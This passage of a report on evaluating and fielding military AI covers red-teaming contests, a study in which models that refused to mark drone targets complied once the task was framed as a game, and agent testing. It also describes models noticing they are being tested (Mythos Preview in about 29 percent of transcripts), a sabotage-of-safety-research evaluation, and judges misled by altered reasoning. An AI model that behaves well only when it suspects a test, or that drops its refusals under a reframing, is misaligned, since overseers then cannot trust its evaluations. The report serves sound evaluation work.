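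Developers can train their models to resist the attacks shared with them. This is one reason to share attacks, but it also makes the saved attacks a poorer test, because a model may learn to recognise the old wording and still follow the same instruction in new words. Some attacks also imitate the internal format of one model and lose their effect on a new model that uses a different format.

A newer model may also be more robust in general, and the two explanations are hard to tell apart using a saved set. Of the saved attacks, 16 percent worked on Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the contest, compared with 45 percent on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants had designed 344 of the attacks against the older model, which explains part of the gap. But even if all 344 worked again, about 37 percent of the others must have worked on it too. Gemini 3 Pro therefore resisted these attacks better, but nobody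 had yet spent three weeks designing attacks against it.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also argues that security tests have to keep changing because real attackers adapt to each target. Dziemian and colleagues hope to update their benchmark every three months through new contests. The ministry can still run its saved attacks after every software update, because an old attack that starts working again is a clear warning. Even if none of them works, the ministry needs a red team to look for new attacks before it can claim that the agent withstands attack.

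### Refusal and the Vals AI study

In November 2026, the evaluation company Vals AI published *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), a study of whether general-purpose models would help choose military targets. The tests used drone images (mostly of synthetic scenes), a simulated battlefield survey and satellite images of Minab in Iran, where a US strike in February had hit a school beside a military complex. EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026) reports that the study tested 14 models from eight developers.

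Most models usually complied, and many that refused at first complied when the testers presented the task as a game. *You Can Trick Claude Into Drone Striking Civilians and Wounded Soldiers* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra marked at least one target in 6 percent of cases without the game story and 92 percent with it. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the figures were 36 and 82 percent. In the drone scenes, models often marked civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers.

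The study tests whether models refuse requests and how easily rewording a request overcomes the refusal. It does not test how robustly a model finds targets, and Vals AI states that it did not specifically evaluate targeting accuracy or performance in real US military work.

The results for the Minab school show why evaluators should separate refusal from accuracy. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 22 of 32 trials (69 percent) without the game story and 23 of 32 (72 percent) with it, so the story made no measurable difference. Three OpenAI models never marked the school without the story, but did so in 28 to 41 percent of trials with it. Their score of zero could mean that they correctly identified the school or refused the task. The increase suggests that refusal played a part, although a model told it is playing a game might also use a looser definition of a target.

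Testers disagree on whether a refusal is a success, so the same answer could raise a model's score on one test and lower it on another. Vals AI treats compliance as the problem because it wants developers to add safeguards. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, count refusal as the failure because soldiers may need a quick answer to a legitimate question.

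A model's abilities need to be tested separately. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) reports that models could do some military and intelligence work that previously required scarce, highly trained experts.

To test a model that labels drone images for an analyst, the ministry could use images with known contents and record how often the model refuses, how many military vehicles it finds and how many civilians it wrongly marks. It could then repeat the test with haze, hidden instructions and reworded requests. Suppose the model refuses 50 of 100 requests and wrongly marks a civilian in 20 of the other 50. Its error rate is 20 percent of all requests but 40 percent of those it answers. If a later version answers all 100 requests with the same 40 percent error rate, it will wrongly mark civilians in 40 images, although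 its ability to tell civilians from soldiers has not changed.

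## What a passed test supports when deciding to field a system

Suppose the ministry's detector has passed its tests. It found 93 percent of the vehicles in the sealed images, more than 75 percent in every condition, and 74 percent of the vehicles that an attacker tried to hide. The ministry still has to decide whether to field the detector, or put it into operational use. The scores measure its performance in the tests, so the ministry needs reasons to expect similar results in a war.

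### The claim, the evidence and the argument

In an assurance case, those reasons form the argument that connects the test evidence to the claim. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) separates three jobs. Testers produce data, evaluators judge the data against stated criteria, and an authority that is usually outside the test organisation decides whether to field the system. That authority also considers operational need, cost and schedule. It might reasonably accept a weak case if convoys currently travel with no warning.

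If the margin of error does not reach down to 90 percent, the main score supports this claim:

> Version 2.1 of the detector finds at least 90 percent of the vehicles in still images that the drone's standard camera takes in conditions like those at the test sites.

The commander needs a broader claim to be true:

> Throughout next year's deployment, drone crews who use the detector will warn convoys about enemy vehicles in time to avoid them.

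The test report does not connect the two. The ministry needs an argument with at least five steps, and each step needs its own support:

| Step in the argument | Possible support |
|---|---|
| Finding vehicles in still images leads to useful warnings | Trials that measure how early the warnings arrive |
| Conditions and enemy methods will match those in the test | Coverage checks and intelligence reports |
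| The fielded drone will have the same model, camera and computer | A record of every version and change |
| Crews will notice the detector's marks and respond sensibly | Exercises with ordinary crews |
| The detector will work alongside the drone's other parts | Tests of the complete drone |

If the ministry is 90 percent sure of each of the five steps, and the steps hold or fail independently, it can be only 59 percent sure that all five hold (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). The broader claim might still be true if one step fails, for example because experienced crews make up for a poor display, but the test score would then be weak evidence for it.

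### Scores that measure the wrong thing

A detector can pass a test that doesn't measure what the buyer wants. The ministry's written claim allows one false alarm per 20 images. If the drone analyses one image per second, that is 180 false alarms an hour, and the operator would probably stop looking at them. A limit on false alarms per hour of flight would be closer to what the crews need.

A score for an AI agent's final result can miss harmful steps. The supply agent from the previous section might deliver the right spare parts after cancelling another unit's order to free up the stock. Evaluators can catch this by checking every action, but this is slow, so some use a language model as the judge. Richard and colleagues cite research in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised such a judge's false-positive rate by up to 90 percent. They recommend validating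 these judges before relying on them, and using them to flag cases for human review rather than to certify a system.

### Changes after the test

Test evidence becomes less relevant as the enemy adapts. Suppose that after six months the enemy has covered a fifth of its vehicles with a new kind of netting, and the detector finds only 50 percent of those. Its average detection rate falls from 93 to 84.4 percent (0.8 × 93 + 0.2 × 50), although the software has not changed. A supplier's update could do similar damage if it improved detection on farmland but made it worse in the desert.

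An agent's behaviour can also change because of what it stores in memory. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that maintains a picture of the ships around a naval task group and keeps its memory from one watch to the next. It stores its own inferences together with sensor observations, so the officer who takes over cannot tell which is which. The agent's behaviour may drift as these inferences build up. A rule requiring a new test after every software update would not trigger a retest, because the software has not been updated.

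### Crews who trust the system too little or too much

People may use a system differently in service than in a trial. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* describes a DARPA air combat programme in which expert test pilots could override an AI system flying the aircraft. They often did so too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics. A test of the software alone would not have shown this.

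Crews can also approve whatever the system recommends. Approval rates rise both when a system becomes more reliable and when staff stop checking, so a 98 percent approval rate is poor evidence of careful oversight. Richard and colleagues therefore want organisations to record when operators reject a recommendation and why. During exercises, the ministry could also insert some marks it knows are wrong. If crews accept 45 of 50 wrong marks, their approval in service is a weak check.

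### Parts that fail only together

The drone's computer might run the detector and the navigation software well in separate tests but skip every second image when it runs both, a problem neither test would reveal.

Combining AI models can also create weaknesses. In an experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43 percent of the time by using two models together, although each model complied less than 3 percent of the time when attacked alone. Safe test results for each model are therefore not enough to show that the combination is safe. The attacker chose that combination to cause harm, so the 43 percent figure does not predict how often a military system would fail.

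A combination of AI agents can fail even when each agent works correctly. Suppose a planning agent asks three other agents for a supply plan, a strike plan and a reconnaissance plan. Each plan is sound on its own, but the three are based on the troops being in different places on the same day. Evaluators would find the contradiction only by testing the combined plan.

### Models that recognise a test

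Unlike the vehicle detector, a language model can notice signs of a test, such as invented names or an unusually convenient chance to break a rule. If it then behaves better than it would in service, its score will be too good.

Researchers have started to measure how often models notice that they are being tested. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, placed four models in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company and tested whether they would sabotage safety research and whether they could tell a test from real use. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29 percent of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. The rate was higher in scenarios about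 resisting shutdown or working with a lot of autonomy, where an accurate result matters most.

A model that suspects it is being tested does not necessarily change its behaviour. Evaluators can compare the runs in which it mentions a suspicion with the runs in which it doesn't, but there may be very few runs without a mention. Suppose a model mentions a suspicion in 950 of 1,000 runs and breaks no rules in the other 50. The evaluators can be 95 percent confident only that it breaks rules in less than about 6 percent of runs without such a mention (1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058). The comparison also isn't fair if some scenarios arouse more suspicion than others, and a model might suspect a test without writing that down.

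More realistic tests would help, for example ones built from copies of past supply requests. The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that control should depend less on tests before deployment and more on staged deployment, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorisation.

### The study of agents in military command

In June 2026, the Pentagon announced Agent Network, an AI system for command and control. Command and control means directing military forces, including planning, coordination and allocating units. The system's agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present options to commanders. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight".

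In August, Richard and colleagues examined whether existing methods could fulfil promises like this one. They collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO ones, and worked out what each practice assumes about the system under test. They found eight assumptions and argue that agents weaken all of them:

| Assumption behind the tests | How an agent weakens it |
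|---|---|
| Behaviour falls into classes, so a few cases can stand for many | It invents new sequences of actions |
| Testers can specify the inputs in advance | It chooses which sources to consult |
| The set of connected tools and systems is fixed | It can gain tools and other agents after the test |
| Repeated trials are independent samples of a stable process | Small early differences carry over into later steps |
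| Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Its memory changes its behaviour without an update |
| The objective stays the same | It changes priorities as the situation develops |
| A part behaves the same inside the whole system | Its input is another agent's unpredictable output |
| An operator can supervise the system | It may act too fast, or on too many things, to follow |

An example from the study shows the problem with classes of behaviour. An agent proposes moving a maintenance unit from one support area to another. It also proposes moving the unit that protects the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. A tester who classifies both as "unit reassignments" might test only the harmless one.

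Repeated trials are needed even to compare designs. Richard and colleagues cite a finding that seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents had effects smaller than the variation between runs. A buyer who ran each design once could easily choose the worse one.

These are good reasons for doubt, but Richard and colleagues did not test any agents. They inferred the weaknesses from descriptions of agents and test methods, and they relied on public documents, so classified programmes may have solved some of the problems. A buyer can also make several of the old methods' assumptions hold again by restricting the agent. If the ministry fixes the supply agent's list of tools and wipes its memory after every request, the old methods work much better. These restrictions make the agent less useful, however, and in the naval example above, wiping the memory would defeat the purpose.

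### Narrower claims about agents

The study concludes that the public record does not support broad claims about how a whole system of agents will behave. It finds four narrower kinds of claim more promising, provided that the methods behind them mature. For the ministry's supply agent, they might look like this:

| Kind of claim | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent has a limited mission | It handles routine requests for spare parts from listed units and passes everything else to a clerk |
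| Evaluators can judge the whole sequence of actions | The log shows whether the agent checked the stock and the officer's authority before it placed an order |
| Software enforces the critical rules | The ordering system rejects any order without an officer's approval |
| Evaluators have measured the variation between runs | The agent completes the same request correctly in at least 95 of 100 runs |

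The rule in the ordering system is probably the most dependable of these. Separate software blocks the order whatever the model is trying to do, so the rule works even if the model behaved well only because it recognised a test. But programmers can enforce only what they can define precisely, such as a rule about approvals. They cannot write a rule that makes the agent "support the advance" sensibly.

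The idea of limiting the mission comes from self-driving cars, whose developers specify on which roads, in what weather and at what speeds a car may operate. Richard and colleagues warn that this is harder in war, because an adversary is trying to change the conditions. They also leave open how to show that people can supervise agents effectively, since that requires experiments with operators and a stable measure of how the agents normally perform. Without that evidence, a promise of human oversight guarantees that an operator is present, but not that the operator can supervise the agents effectively.

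### Whether more benchmarking would help

The Federation of American Scientists memo focuses on a shortage of test evidence. It argues that the Pentagon has no standard, enforceable safety benchmarks for AI and depends too much on tests that are led by suppliers or improvised for individual purchases. It proposes a shared repository of benchmarks under the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), with tests and red-teaming before the Pentagon awards a contract and further tests after deployment. It also recommends simulations of particular regions, tests of people and AI working together, and another $10 million for testing and research.

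The memo is right that buyers need common tests to compare suppliers. A bad benchmark score can also be enough reason to reject a product, even when a good score would not be enough to justify fielding it. An agent that mishandles a third of ordinary requests in a quiet simulated office is unlikely to do better in a war.

However, more test items would not fix a weak argument. Another 10,000 simulated requests would narrow the margin of error on the supply agent's score, but would not show how it behaves after six months of accumulated memory or with a newly connected tool. The memo proposes retesting after deployment, which addresses part of this problem, but acknowledges that experts have not agreed how often to retest.

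Neither document has the evidence to decide the question. The memo does not compare programmes that used benchmarks early with programmes that didn't, and the command-and-control study has no data on how agents that passed their tests performed in the field. The better investment depends on the system. Version 2.1 of the vehicle detector has no memory, does not choose its inputs and always gives the same answer to the same input, so most of the eight assumptions hold. Adding new sites and vehicles to its benchmark would directly strengthen the case for fielding it. For an agent with a long memory and a growing set of tools, a basic benchmark is useful for screening out weak products, but after that the ministry should spend more on enforceable limits and monitoring.

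### NIST's pilot with three kinds of test

Testing the same system in several ways can reveal weak steps in the argument. NIST does this in its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. The *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) combines model testing to confirm claimed abilities, red-teaming to stress applications, and field testing to study how people normally use them.

Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot. NIST chose harmless tasks to stand in for more serious ones. For example, a chatbot that had to discuss a television series without revealing the plot represented systems that must protect private or dangerous information. The other chatbots planned meals and trips. Annotators then assessed 508 conversations, and users filled in questionnaires.

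NIST (2025) published example results for three of the applications. Scores run from 0 to 10, and a higher score means more risk:

| Task | Model test, annotators | Red team, annotators | Red team, participants | Field test, annotators | Field test, participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 0.72 | 3.52 | 2.24 | 3.06 | 1.67 | 2.88 |
| Television series | 2.29 | 3.75 | 3.34 | 3.58 | 5.00 | 4.29 |
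| Meal planning | 6.30 | 3.74 | 3.05 | 3.56 | 2.03 | 6.30 |

The travel planner looked almost risk-free in the model test but not when people used it. The meal planner did much worse in the model test than with people. One likely reason is that the model tests used very few prompts, five about travel and eight about meals, and one of the eight was a request for hamburgers and hot dogs "the more raw, the better". People who used the travel planner also gave it a lower risk score than the annotators did, perhaps because travellers do not always notice factual errors.

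These figures are only a rough guide. NIST warns against comparing the applications with each other, and the annotators' questions differed somewhat between the kinds of test. The table has no margins of error, though NIST plans to develop ways to measure uncertainty. In 111 of 741 judgements (15 percent), the annotators could not tell whether a chatbot had broken its rules.

NIST averages the annotators' and participants' scores within each of the three tests, then takes the highest, and therefore worst, result as the overall score. A good result from the red team therefore cannot cancel out a bad one from ordinary users. This rule makes sense for a ministry that wants to find the weakest part of its case. In GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, NIST official Mark Przybocki says a single number is "often insufficient" to describe how a complex system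 performs. The programme does not certify products.

The ministry could do the same with its drone by using the sealed images, a red team on a test range, and ordinary crews on routine patrols. If the detector does well on the images but crews still miss vehicles on patrol, the ministry knows to look at the display, the workload or the training before it pays for a better model.

### Staged fielding and monitoring

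Some evidence can come only from real use, and the ministry can collect it with less risk by fielding the detector in stages. First, the detector could run on real flights without showing its results to the crew, while analysts search the same images. Next, crews could see its marks while analysts still check every image. The ministry would let crews rely on the detector, with checks on a random sample, only if it did well in both stages.

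Measuring misses is difficult in the field because nobody has a list of the enemy's vehicles, and the analysts may miss the same well-hidden truck as the detector. The ministry could partly solve this by parking 50 of its own vehicles in varied places each month and recording how many the detector finds. This would reveal a damaged camera or a bad update, but it would not reveal new enemy camouflage unless the crews copied it.

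The ministry then needs a rule for when to act. Suppose it orders a retest in any month when the detector misses nine or more of the 50 vehicles. If the true detection rate is still 92 percent, chance alone will trigger a retest in fewer than 2 percent of months. If the rate has fallen to 80 percent, the ministry has about a 69 percent chance of catching the drop in any given month and about a 91 percent chance of catching it within two months. A lower threshold would catch problems sooner but cause more unnecessary retests.

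Evaluators should always compare later results with the original test result. A detector that loses one percentage point a month may never look much worse than it did the month before, but it will lose 12 points in a year. For agents, Richard and colleagues describe keeping a frozen copy of the version that passed. Evaluators regularly give this copy a sample of real inputs and compare its actions with those of the agent in service. A difference shows that the agent has changed, though someone still has to judge whether the change is for the worse.

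### Evidence with an expiry date

Richard and colleagues propose that where tests cannot settle a question, someone should own the remaining uncertainty and the evidence should have conditions under which it expires. For the vehicle detector, the ministry could write:

> The test results for version 2.1 expire after 12 months, or sooner if anyone changes the model, the camera or the onboard computer, if the force moves to terrain outside the operating domain, if intelligence reports a new kind of concealment, or if the detector misses nine or more of the 50 known vehicles in a month. Once they expire, the head of drone operations has seven days to restrict the detector, withdraw it or accept the risk in writing until a retest.

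The fixed date is meant to catch changes that nobody noticed. The named officer matters because a force in combat may have no replacement for the detector and could otherwise keep using it without anyone deciding to. The 12-month period is a guess. One of the main questions Richard and colleagues leave open is how much change should trigger a new test.

Expiry does not have to mean repeating every test. US medical regulators let manufacturers agree a limited range of future changes in advance, and the command-and-control study suggests the same approach. The ministry might agree in advance to allow retraining on new farmland images, provided the new version passes the existing tests, but require a full evaluation for a new camera.

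### How results enter US purchasing

The Pentagon buys much of its software through the Software Acquisition Pathway, which has a planning phase followed by repeated cycles of development and delivery. During planning, a programme writes a test strategy that sets out how it will test the software and what evidence a release needs. An official called the decision authority approves the move to the next phase and accepts the programme's risks.

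*Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, a June 2026 study, followed an imaginary AI targeting system through the planning phase and compared it with ordinary flight-planning software. It rated the guidance on five subjects:

| Subject | Guidance for the AI system | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Explicit | AI-specific advice is in supplementary documents |
| Data and data rights | Partial | No minimum standards for labels, versions or records of origin |
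| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | No required record that links a release to its data and model |
| Management after fielding | Partial | No clear triggers for retraining or renewed approval |
| Human oversight | Partial | No standard review point or document |

Even a good test result is weaker evidence if a programme cannot show which model and data went into a release, because it then cannot prove that the fielded version is the one that passed.

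A White House budget office memorandum of April 2025 provides some support for managing systems after fielding. It backs contract terms for continued testing and for performance standards that new versions must meet, and it recommends test data that the agency controls. But it does not specify how large a drop in performance should lead to retraining. The study warns that programmes could therefore treat a major change to a model as a routine software update. It recommends requiring programmes to define, during planning, what would trigger retraining, a return to an earlier version, or renewed approval.

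One analyst made all the ratings, so others might have drawn the line between "explicit" and "partial" differently. The study also covers the rules as they stood in November 2025, and later amendments could have closed some of the gaps. A separate directive, 3000.09, applies to weapons. The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists the version reissued in January 2023 as the current US policy. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force, and a high detection score does not show that a system meets this requirement.

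### The UK rules on dependable AI

In Britain, the main rules are in the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), also known as JSP 936. It uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for recommended practice. Several of the compulsory ones concern the step from test to field:

- Teams must test AI across its whole operating domain, including the boundaries and realistic unusual cases, and must show that it behaves safely when inputs fall outside the domain.
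- After an update, they must test both old and new behaviours.
- If they tested the AI in a different environment from the final one, they must analyse the differences and deal with them.
- After a substantial change to the system that hosts the AI, such as a new processor, they must show that it still performs satisfactorily.

The section on verification and validation is less strict about the argument. Teams "should" provide evidence that their testing was sufficient, such as measures of how much of the operating domain the testing covered. A team could therefore run every compulsory test in that section and give only a thin explanation of why the results justify fielding the system.

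The directive's cover note describes it as an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many supporting tools were still in development. Teams that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how they will. The MOD promised to review the directive at least every two years, which made a review due by November 2026, but it does not appear to have published a newer version. Its *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), a June letter from the department's leaders, calls for much faster adoption and promises to develop a legal and ethical framework for AI. The MOD also plans to explore, with the AI Security Institute, ways to "rapidly evaluate any model, from any supplier for any task". A quick general evaluation could help the MOD reject weak models, but it would still need evidence about the particular camera, crew and enemy.

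Faster purchasing leaves less time to gather that evidence. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that software and AI can now go through a three-month fast lane. Contracts worth more than £20 million previously took an average of 6.5 years to award. Nobody can plan, film and label a dataset like the ministry's in three months, so buyers will need existing shared datasets. The MOD has also set up an AI Model Arena to test models in realistic missions and under attack, but CSIS finds that it lacks permanent status and an established way to pass its results to the people who monitor systems in service.

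The directive requires monitoring and continued assurance, but according to CSIS these duties have not yet become concrete contract terms. CSIS recommends agreeing in advance what will prompt a decision to retrain, such as falling performance, incident reports from operators or a change in the operating environment, and who will make that decision. It also recommends that contracts fund this work, because suppliers may otherwise treat monitoring as optional.

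CSIS would let routine updates, such as retraining on recent data from the same operating domain, get faster approval than a new model design or a new domain. This is reasonable as long as routine updates are still tested, since retraining can make a model worse at something it used to do well. The British rules would still require tests of old and new behaviours for a version 2.2 of the vehicle detector, retrained on new images of the same terrain.
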